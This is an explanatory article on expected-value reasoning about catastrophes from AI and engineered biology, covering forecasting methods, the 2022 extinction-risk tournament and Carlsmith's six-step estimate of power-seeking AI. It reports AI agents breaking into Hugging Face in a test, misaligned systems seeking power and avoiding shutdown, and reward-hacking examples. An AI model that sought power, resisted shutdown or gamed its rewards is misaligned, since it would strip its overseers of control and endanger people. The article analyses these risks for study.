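# Expected-value reasoning about catastrophes from AI and engineered biology

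## What is the expected-value argument for preventing an AI or biotechnology catastrophe?

Expected-value reasoning is a way to decide how much money or effort to put into preventing a disaster that may never happen. One multiplies the harm the disaster would do by how much an action would lower its probability, then compares the result with the money or effort the action requires. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have applied this reasoning to the destruction of humanity. They often discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology, which is the deliberate alteration or construction of organisms such as viruses. Many who reason this way conclude that even a small reduction in the chance of such a catastrophe is worth more than almost anything else the same effort could achieve.

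### How AI or engineered biology could cause a catastrophe

With AI, much of the worry concerns loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The problem starts because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn to pursue. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such an error is harmless in a game, but it would matter much more in a system that had access to power grids or bank accounts and could copy itself to other computers.

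In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that extra resources and continued operation can help an AI system with many different tasks, so it might seek them without any hostile aim. They add that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They made that judgment before July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

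Deliberate misuse is a different danger because it can occur even when the system works as its makers intended. General-purpose AI can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the practical difficulty of laboratory work still holds novices back. A group might also use powerful AI to seize control of a country or the world.

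An engineered pandemic could happen with or without AI. The Spanish flu of 1918–19 killed over 3% of the world's population. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an older introduction from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes the fear that someone will build a virus as contagious as the Spanish flu but deadlier, able to spread for years before anyone notices. Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to control because they require huge factories and rare materials, but a designer virus might require only a laboratory and a couple of people with doctorates in biology. It could also be released by accident, since pathogens can escape from laboratories.

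An accident, meaning any disaster nobody intends, can also be slow. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill everyone by who, if anyone, intended the killing: no one, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, or the AI itself. In the scenario for "no one", robots come to dominate the economy and the electorate, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. In the scenario about companies, a robotics firm at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases a lethal pathogen, so the catastrophe involves both AI and biotechnology. These invented scenarios illustrate how such catastrophes could happen but are not evidence of how likely they are.

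### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe and bad use

Discussions of the subject go wrong quickly when people use these terms interchangeably, because the losses differ enormously in size.

Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, defined as at least 10% in most recent forecasts, but leaves recovery possible. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be the worst event in history, but on its own it would only be a global catastrophe. Predicting extinction takes a further argument, because people live in scattered places and very different circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone making that prediction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

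Some existential catastrophes kill no one. Disempowerment is a permanent loss of human control over the future. It could happen gradually, as people hand over one decision after another to machines, but the loss is not permanent as long as people can take those decisions back. In cases of bad use, some or all humans stay in charge but use their new powers for something of little worth, such as a tyranny that AI makes impossible to overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls the general type "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches something close to the greatest technological power possible, but in a way that is dismally flawed and cannot be put right. Bad use is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and forfeits most of what the future could have been.

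### Expected value and the formula

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and walking dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, since the walker stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

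If the scores change to 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference stays the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. An expected-value calculation therefore requires an estimate of how much worse extinction is than a recession or a war, not just the judgment that it is worse.

For a catastrophe, let *p* be its probability if nobody acts, and let *d* be the amount by which some action lowers that probability. Let *A* be the value of the future if humanity avoids the catastrophe and *C* the value if it happens. Without the action, the expected value is *p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *A*. With it, the expected value is (*p* − *d*) × *C* + (1 − *p* + *d*) × *A*, less the cost. Subtract one from the other and most of the terms cancel:

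**benefit of the action = *d* × (*A* − *C*) − cost**

In words: the fall in probability, times the difference between the two futures, minus the cost, with everything in the same units.

Because the original probability *p* has dropped out, someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 1% should pay the same for a cut of 0.1 percentage points if they agree about *A* and *C*. The size of the risk still matters indirectly, because it limits how large the cut can be and because a large risk may be easier to reduce than a small one.

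The formula also doesn't require *C* to be zero or *A* to be positive. Most of the value of the future may survive a global catastrophe, which would make the difference between the two futures much smaller than it is for extinction. If someone expected the future to contain more misery than happiness, *A* would be negative, and the benefit of preventing extinction could be negative too.

### Gowers's eight million lives

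In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gave a very simple version of the calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Jacob Tsimerman, co-author of the taxonomy above, had given up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers writes that he accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, and that this would surely be worth doing.

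The world has roughly 8.3 billion people, so preventing extinction would save 8.3 billion lives, counting only people now alive. Multiplying this by the 0.001 probability that the mathematicians' work prevents extinction gives an expected 8.3 million lives saved. This is an average over a 1 in 1,000 chance that the work saves everyone and a 999 in 1,000 chance that it makes no difference to whether anyone lives.

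The calculation works only if the 0.1% is an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10% risk would fall only to 9.99%, and the expected saving would be 830,000 lives, a tenth as many. The saving also depends on how many people the event would kill. Cutting the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 0.1 percentage points would also save an expected 830,000 lives.

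The estimate of eight million lives has three inputs. The number of people alive is well established, and extinction by definition means that everyone dies. The weak input is the 0.1 percentage points, which Gowers introduces with an "if" and does not defend. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, at least in the short term. The estimate also leaves out the cost, though the salaries of some mathematicians seem small compared with the value of eight million lives.

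People sometimes confuse the expected value of reducing a risk with the expected number of deaths from it. 80,000 Hours multiplies a 3% chance of extinction within a century by a population of 10 billion, its figure for the middle of the century, to get 300 million expected deaths. This measures the size of the problem, but the value of an action depends on how much of the 3% it removes, if any. Disasters that kill over a billion people without ending civilisation also count, and 80,000 Hours adds at least 100 million expected deaths for them.

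### From Parfit to Bostrom

Both of these sums leave out future generations. The best-known form of the argument includes them. It goes back to the end of *Reasons and Persons*, where the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people believe that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. They are right if one counts only the dead. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the 100% war would kill about 83 million more.

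Parfit held that the second difference is "very much greater". The survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. He expected agreement both from classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness and would mourn the happiness lost, and from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but would mourn the loss of future science, art and moral progress.

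Parfit made a claim about the size of a loss, but he attached no probability to it and proposed no action. Bostrom supplied both in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He considered how many lives a civilisation spread across space could support, and how many are lost for every year that its arrival is delayed. He concluded that utilitarians should focus on reducing the risk that it never arrives, rather than on making it arrive sooner. The resources it would use will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes well under 1% of them. Reducing the risk of never getting there by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding that delay.

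In his 2013 paper, Bostrom made the case without assuming space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point", or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save an expected 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom concluded that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. He named advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence among the likely sources of existential risk.

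He also stated his assumptions: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. The figure of a hundred million depends on each of these assumptions.

### What the argument assumes

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) calls this argument's conclusion the "astronomical value thesis". According to this thesis, the most effective things people can do now to lower existential risk are astronomically valuable. The argument requires five premises. Gowers's version can use weaker forms of some of them because it counts only people now alive.

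1. The probability of catastrophe is not negligible. Humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, but Bostrom notes that it has no such record with technologies it has only just invented.

2. The loss would be very large. For Gowers that means eight billion lives. For Bostrom it means nearly all the lives there could ever be, which brings in the assumptions about value just described.

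3. Action now can change the probability. This is the *d* in the formula, and without it even an enormous danger gives nobody anything to do.

4. The effect lasts. Avoiding a catastrophe this century secures a long future only if another one does not follow soon after. In Thorstad's simplest model the risk is the same in every century and an action lowers it only in the present one. The most that such an action can then be worth is one extra century of human life, however long the future might have been. Gowers's sum needs much less here, because the people it counts have only decades left to live.

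5. Expected value is the right guide to what to do. It is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in an entry on its rivals, lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, probabilities too vague to state as single numbers, and aversion to risk.

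## How can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

Weather forecasters can check a 60% chance of rain against what happened on thousands of similar days. Human extinction has never happened and could happen only once, so nobody can check its probability that way. A probability of extinction describes how strongly someone expects it, given the evidence they have.

Betting odds give such a probability a definite meaning. Someone who puts an event at 10% should be equally happy with a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and one that pays $100 if they draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. Nobody could collect on extinction, so a bet on it has to pay the pessimist in advance. Suppose a sceptic hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays the money in 2050 if humanity still exists. A pessimist who puts extinction by then at 10% should be willing to promise up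 to $111, ignoring interest, because a 90% chance of paying $111 costs about $100 on average.

A bet reveals what someone believes, but the belief may still be inaccurate. Forecasters test their accuracy by checking their calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events they put at 10% happen. A single outcome can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, but a few hundred such forecasts are enough to reveal poor calibration. Testing forecasts of 0.1% takes thousands of forecasts, which have to come from questions about much more ordinary events than an unprecedented catastrophe.

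### What the survival record can rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural hazards using only the length of time humans have survived. This method covers hazards nobody has discovered, which adding up the risks from known ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would miss. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, at a rate μ, the probability of surviving for *t* years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. If we count instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the risk that gives a one-in-ten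 chance of survival is 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

These figures are the probability of the record at an assumed level of risk, which differs from the probability of that level of risk given the record. Events with a one-in-ten chance happen fairly often, so the lower figures are likely limits rather than proofs.

This estimate may suffer from survivorship bias, because only a species that survived can make it, and its long record might be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. Suppose this takes a million years on average, but extinction usually comes within a thousand. The few species that succeeded would have done so unusually early, and would see about a thousand years of history behind them rather than humanity's 200,000. When the ability arrives through a single chance step, correcting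 for the bias changes the limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two. The limits fail if science requires a very long preparation of nearly fixed length, so that no species could develop it early. The researchers find this implausible because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change.

The calculation covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen since prehistory. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, cites a caution from the researcher Seth Baum that old hazards may do more damage to a fragile modern civilisation than they did to early humans. The survival record is nearly useless for new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and by the same one-in-ten standard, surviving that long rules out only annual extinction risks above about 3%. Capable AI agents have an even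 shorter record, of a few years. The longer record can still be used to compare natural and human-caused risk. If the natural risk of extinction is around 1 in 8,700 per century, anyone who puts extinction this century at even 1% must think that nearly all of the danger comes from human activity.

### Extending the pattern of smaller disasters

Another method is to count past disasters and extend the pattern to larger ones, though the result depends heavily on what one counts. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes how teams of forecasters tried this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest between specialists and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Their estimates of how often a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on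 the period and on which old epidemics they included. The most common answer, 0.3% to 0.35%, implies a chance of 20–24% by 2100. Most forecasters then cut this sharply because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance, a judgement that changed the answer far more than the counting did. The final medians for natural pathogens were 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biological-risk experts.

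The forecasters disagreed about whether to count failed attempts or suspected uses of bioweapons. Most counted only confirmed successes, which gave a historical rate of zero for most of the questions. That rate is not a useful forecast, because the technology is getting easier to use.

Researchers can estimate the probability of a disaster that kills everyone by fitting a curve to smaller disasters and extending it. A well-known calculation for bioweapons does this with a power law, under which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. There are about seven tenfold steps between a thousand deaths and eight billion. If each step makes events three times rarer, extinction is about 2,200 times rarer than a disaster with a thousand deaths. If each step makes them four times rarer, extinction is about 16,000 times rarer. Data on small events can rarely distinguish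 such similar slopes. The curve also may not continue as far as extinction, because the last survivors of a plague would live in remote places, and reaching them may require something other than a bigger plague.

### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

When a catastrophe has no past cases, an analyst can split the scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones. The probability that A, B and C all happen is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate for AI uses this method. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence without assigning probabilities, which runs from a hazardous AI system through large-scale spread and failed intervention to failed recovery. They say every step needs its own evidence. For example, a system's high exam scores are not evidence that governments would fail to stop it.

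Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives the wrong answer if the analyst ignores how each step depends on the earlier ones. If four safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all four fail one time in 10,000. But suppose there is a 5% chance of a frantic race between companies, in which each safeguard fails 80% of the time, while in calmer conditions each fails about 6% of the time. Each safeguard still has an overall failure rate of 10%, but the chance that all four fail is now about 2%, or 200 times higher. Splitting a story into many steps makes this mistake easier. It also lowers the estimate when the analyst is cautious about each step. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, even if the analyst wrote 90% only out of reluctance to write 99%.

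Leaving out paths to a catastrophe also makes the total probability too low. If a catastrophe could come about in three unrelated ways, each with a 2% chance, the total is nearly 6%, but even a careful study of only one of them will find 2%. Leaving out a barrier, such as people's attempts to recover, makes the total too high.

### Allowing for a faulty argument

A calculation can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction in 2010. The number at the end of a calculation is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, so the full probability needs a second term:

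**P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)**

An estimate of a catastrophe's probability should account for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of 1 in a million. The calculated risk adds almost nothing to this, so the total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. A second argument with different assumptions would improve the estimate, whereas calculating the original figure to more decimal places would not.

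ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that estimates of the chance of disaster at the RHIC, a particle collider, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. That range is so wide that the choice of argument seems to have mattered more than the arithmetic. Collisions between cosmic rays provide some separate reassurance, since they reach much higher energies and happen all the time without destroying anything.

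Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed can also lower a risk estimate. If a chain of steps gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, but the reasoning has a 30% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 5%, the corrected estimate is 36.5%. The weak point of this method is the estimate of risk if the reasoning is flawed. That number can't be derived from the flawed argument, so it usually comes from judgement.

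### Asking the experts

Researchers often collect such judgements by survey. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them thought there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Those percentages are shares of researchers, but people sometimes misread them as probabilities of extinction. The survey is good evidence that serious concern is common in the field, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because knowing how to build a system is a different skill from forecasting how governments and armies will respond to it.

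The format of a question can change estimates enormously. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if the question asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible. That is plausible, but a critic pointed out that even a much smaller effect could cause thousandfold errors.

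### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts, and paid them partly for persuading each other. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, argued, wrote joint summaries of the best reasons on each side, and revised their forecasts over four stages. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

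The tournament's organisers could not simply pay for accurate forecasts of extinction, because participants could safely answer "zero", knowing that nobody would be alive to collect a prize if they were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the prize money therefore rewarded persuasive arguments, forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and predictions of what other participants would say. Rewarding this last kind of prediction is called reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) had recommended for questions that nobody can score objectively. On every question about the years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. Those whose predictions were closest got the highest scores.

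Some evidence suggests that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions. But members of a group can predict each other's forecasts perfectly even when they all share the same mistake. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, found that the best scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. She also found that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they were a small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

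These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The figures for pathogens are much less reliable than those for AI. The organisers feared spreading dangerous ideas, so they kept the questions about pathogens out of the main contest and asked them in a separate survey, without discussion or written reasons. Williams reports that only seven biological-risk experts answered the final round.

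The gap between the columns matters for an expected-value calculation because nobody can remove more risk than there is. Gowers's figure of eight million lives depends on cutting the risk of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points. That cut would remove a thirtieth of the risk on the experts' median, but more than a quarter on the superforecasters'. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters put the entire risk at only a tenth of that cut.

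The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But when Hadshar and the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, possibly because they thought other people were neglecting it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views on the risks in four months. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the format, saying that slow written exchanges with near-strangers are a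 poor way to settle disagreements.

Recruitment may explain part of the original gap. About 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' medians therefore can't represent expert opinion in general, though neither fact shows which group was right.

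### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across this result and those on three standard tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

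The rest of the results don't support trusting the experts more about extinction. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the track record gives hardly any reason to prefer one column of the table to the other.

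### Forecasts with an "if"

A conditional forecast can show where a disagreement lies. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who now think they underestimated the speed of AI should raise their estimate, perhaps fourfold. They would still be well below the experts, because the two groups also disagree about what happens once such systems exist. Some forecasters argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, while others thought it might use up resources that everyone needs to survive.

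Conditional forecasts can also identify events worth watching for. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on extinction from AI, and turned their answers into 75 questions that can be definitively settled. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their view. A question is informative only if the event is reasonably likely and would shift their view reasonably far. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, though eight people is a very small sample.

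As in the formula for flawed arguments, an overall estimate should equal the average of the estimates with and without a given event, weighted by the probability of each case. If the event would raise the estimate, its failure to happen must therefore lower it. For example, someone who puts extinction at 1%, and thinks that an event with a 10% chance would raise this to 5%, should lower the estimate to about 0.56% if the event doesn't happen.

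Williams suggests asking for forecasts that assume particular policies. Using these forecasts to estimate *d*, the fall in probability that an action brings about, requires care. For example, governments might sign a strict AI treaty only after a terrible accident, which would be a sign that the technology is dangerous. The risk given a treaty could then be higher than the risk without one, even if the treaty made everyone safer.

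### Are the numbers meaningless?

Many people think that none of these methods produces a useful number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI should not guide policy, because there is no class of similar past events to count, forecasters get no feedback to learn from, and nobody could check the answer at a useful time. The economist Tim Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting respectable by insisting on precise questions with deadlines, but that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the question is whether all humans will die. Harford suspects that people often exchange such numbers as small talk or to get attention.

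He also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. A mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been right, but the company had not considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

The tournament's two groups had months to discuss extinction from AI, yet their median probabilities still differed by a factor of about eight. Their medians for extinction from engineered pathogens, which they did not discuss, differed by a factor of 100. Quoting any of these figures as a measurement is a misuse of it.

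A decision about whether to prevent a catastrophe depends on its probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose governments could halve the risk of extinction for $10 billion, and they value each of the world's 8.3 billion lives at only $1 million. The spending pays for itself if the risk is above about 1 in 400,000. Governments that decline must think the risk is lower, doubt that the measure would work, or have a better use for the money. They have made a guess either way, and writing it down allows others to correct it.

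Although a guess is unavoidable, any particular guess may be unreliable. An official can test whether the decision changes across the range of serious estimates. Take a measure that costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. It would cost about $32,000 per expected life saved on the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk and $4,000 on the experts'. Both are cheap by the standards of rich countries, so the decision need not wait for agreement on the probability. For engineered pathogens, the same calculation gives $1.2 million and $12,000, so the disagreement could well affect the decision. In both cases, the assumption that the measure removes a hundredth of the risk needs as much scrutiny as the estimate of the risk itself.

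Forecasting smaller disasters can also provide some of the missing feedback. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will be able to check the forecasts of the smaller ones. AI forecasters are good at ordinary questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the best humans were still ahead of individual bots on the forecasting website Metaculus in May 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports an AI system that outranks superforecasters even on questions about novel, one-off events.

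Even if forecasts of small disasters proved accurate, estimating the probability of a large one would still require extrapolation, and the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. A small disaster may also imply either a higher or a lower probability of a large one. An AI accident that killed a thousand people would be evidence of danger, but it might also frighten governments into taking precautions that prevent a worse one.

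## How likely is it that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity?

Published estimates run from about 0.1% to 99.99%, and most come from people who gave a number without showing how they reached it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead split one route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, so anyone who disagrees with his total can see which step they dispute.

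### Carlsmith's six steps

In Carlsmith's scenario, AI systems take power from people because power helps them pursue goals that nobody meant them to have. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power over people would let them do. A system is aligned if it pursues what its designers intended, and misaligned if problems with its goals make it behave in ways they did not intend.

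Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns of the table shift his first five estimates down or up by 15 percentage points.

| Step | Carlsmith | Product so far | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
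| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 65% | 95% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 25% | 55% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% | 50% | 80% |
| The problem grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 25% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% |
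| **Probability of all six** | **5.1%** | | **1.0%** | **17%** |

Someone could reasonably say 50% where Carlsmith says 65%, but moving five of his estimates by 15 points in the same direction lowers the total to 1% or raises it to 17%. Cutting the estimate for incentives by 15 points lowers the total by less than a fifth, while cutting either of the 40% estimates by the same amount lowers it by more than a third. The disagreements most worth settling are therefore about how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a power-seeking system before it was too late.

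In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which mostly affects the probabilities of the first two steps. Treating both as certain and keeping his other four figures gives 9.9%. Those four may need to change too, because if systems arrive sooner, there is less time to work out how to align them.

The estimate also covers only catastrophes in which AI seeks power. The total would be higher if it included the risk of a tyranny that used perfectly obedient AI, or of a slow economic disaster without power-seeking AI.

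### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Carlsmith's figure for power-seeking depends heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal will tend to pursue power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but argues that much less follows from this than people suppose. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once, and one goal can limit how they pursue the others.

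Even an agent that seeks power may not seek much of it. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank to get rich, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over all of humanity. Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems pursuing power to that extreme. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim requires an equally strong argument, and that nobody has supplied one.

The usual argument is that developers will build misaligned systems by mistake. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that achieving it would outweigh any harm to people.

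Researchers have seen training go wrong. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models learn from text on nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

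There are also mathematical arguments. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain model of decision-making, most possible goals favour keeping one's options open, which can be a reason to avoid being switched off. Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not establish the strong claim either, because an agent can keep its own options open without taking away everyone else's.

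The best reply is that GPT-4o's reassuring answer is weak evidence, because we would expect it from both a safe system and a dangerous one. Thorstad himself notes that a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would have no reason to say so. A model can also correctly identify an act as wrong and still do it during hours of unsupervised work. Finally, Carlsmith's step requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways. If companies run millions of copies of many different models, restraint in most of them may not be enough to prevent this.

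Showing that an argument fails to prove a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. If Thorstad persuades a reader to cut the power-seeking step from 65% to 10%, Carlsmith's total falls to 0.8%, which is still eight times the 0.1% reduction in risk that Gowers assumed. To bring the total below 0.1%, the reader would have to put the step at about 1%, and that requires a positive reason to expect that systems nobody has yet built won't seek power. Thorstad's criticism is a good reason to doubt a figure as high as 65% when it rests only on the usefulness of power, but it does not make the danger negligible.

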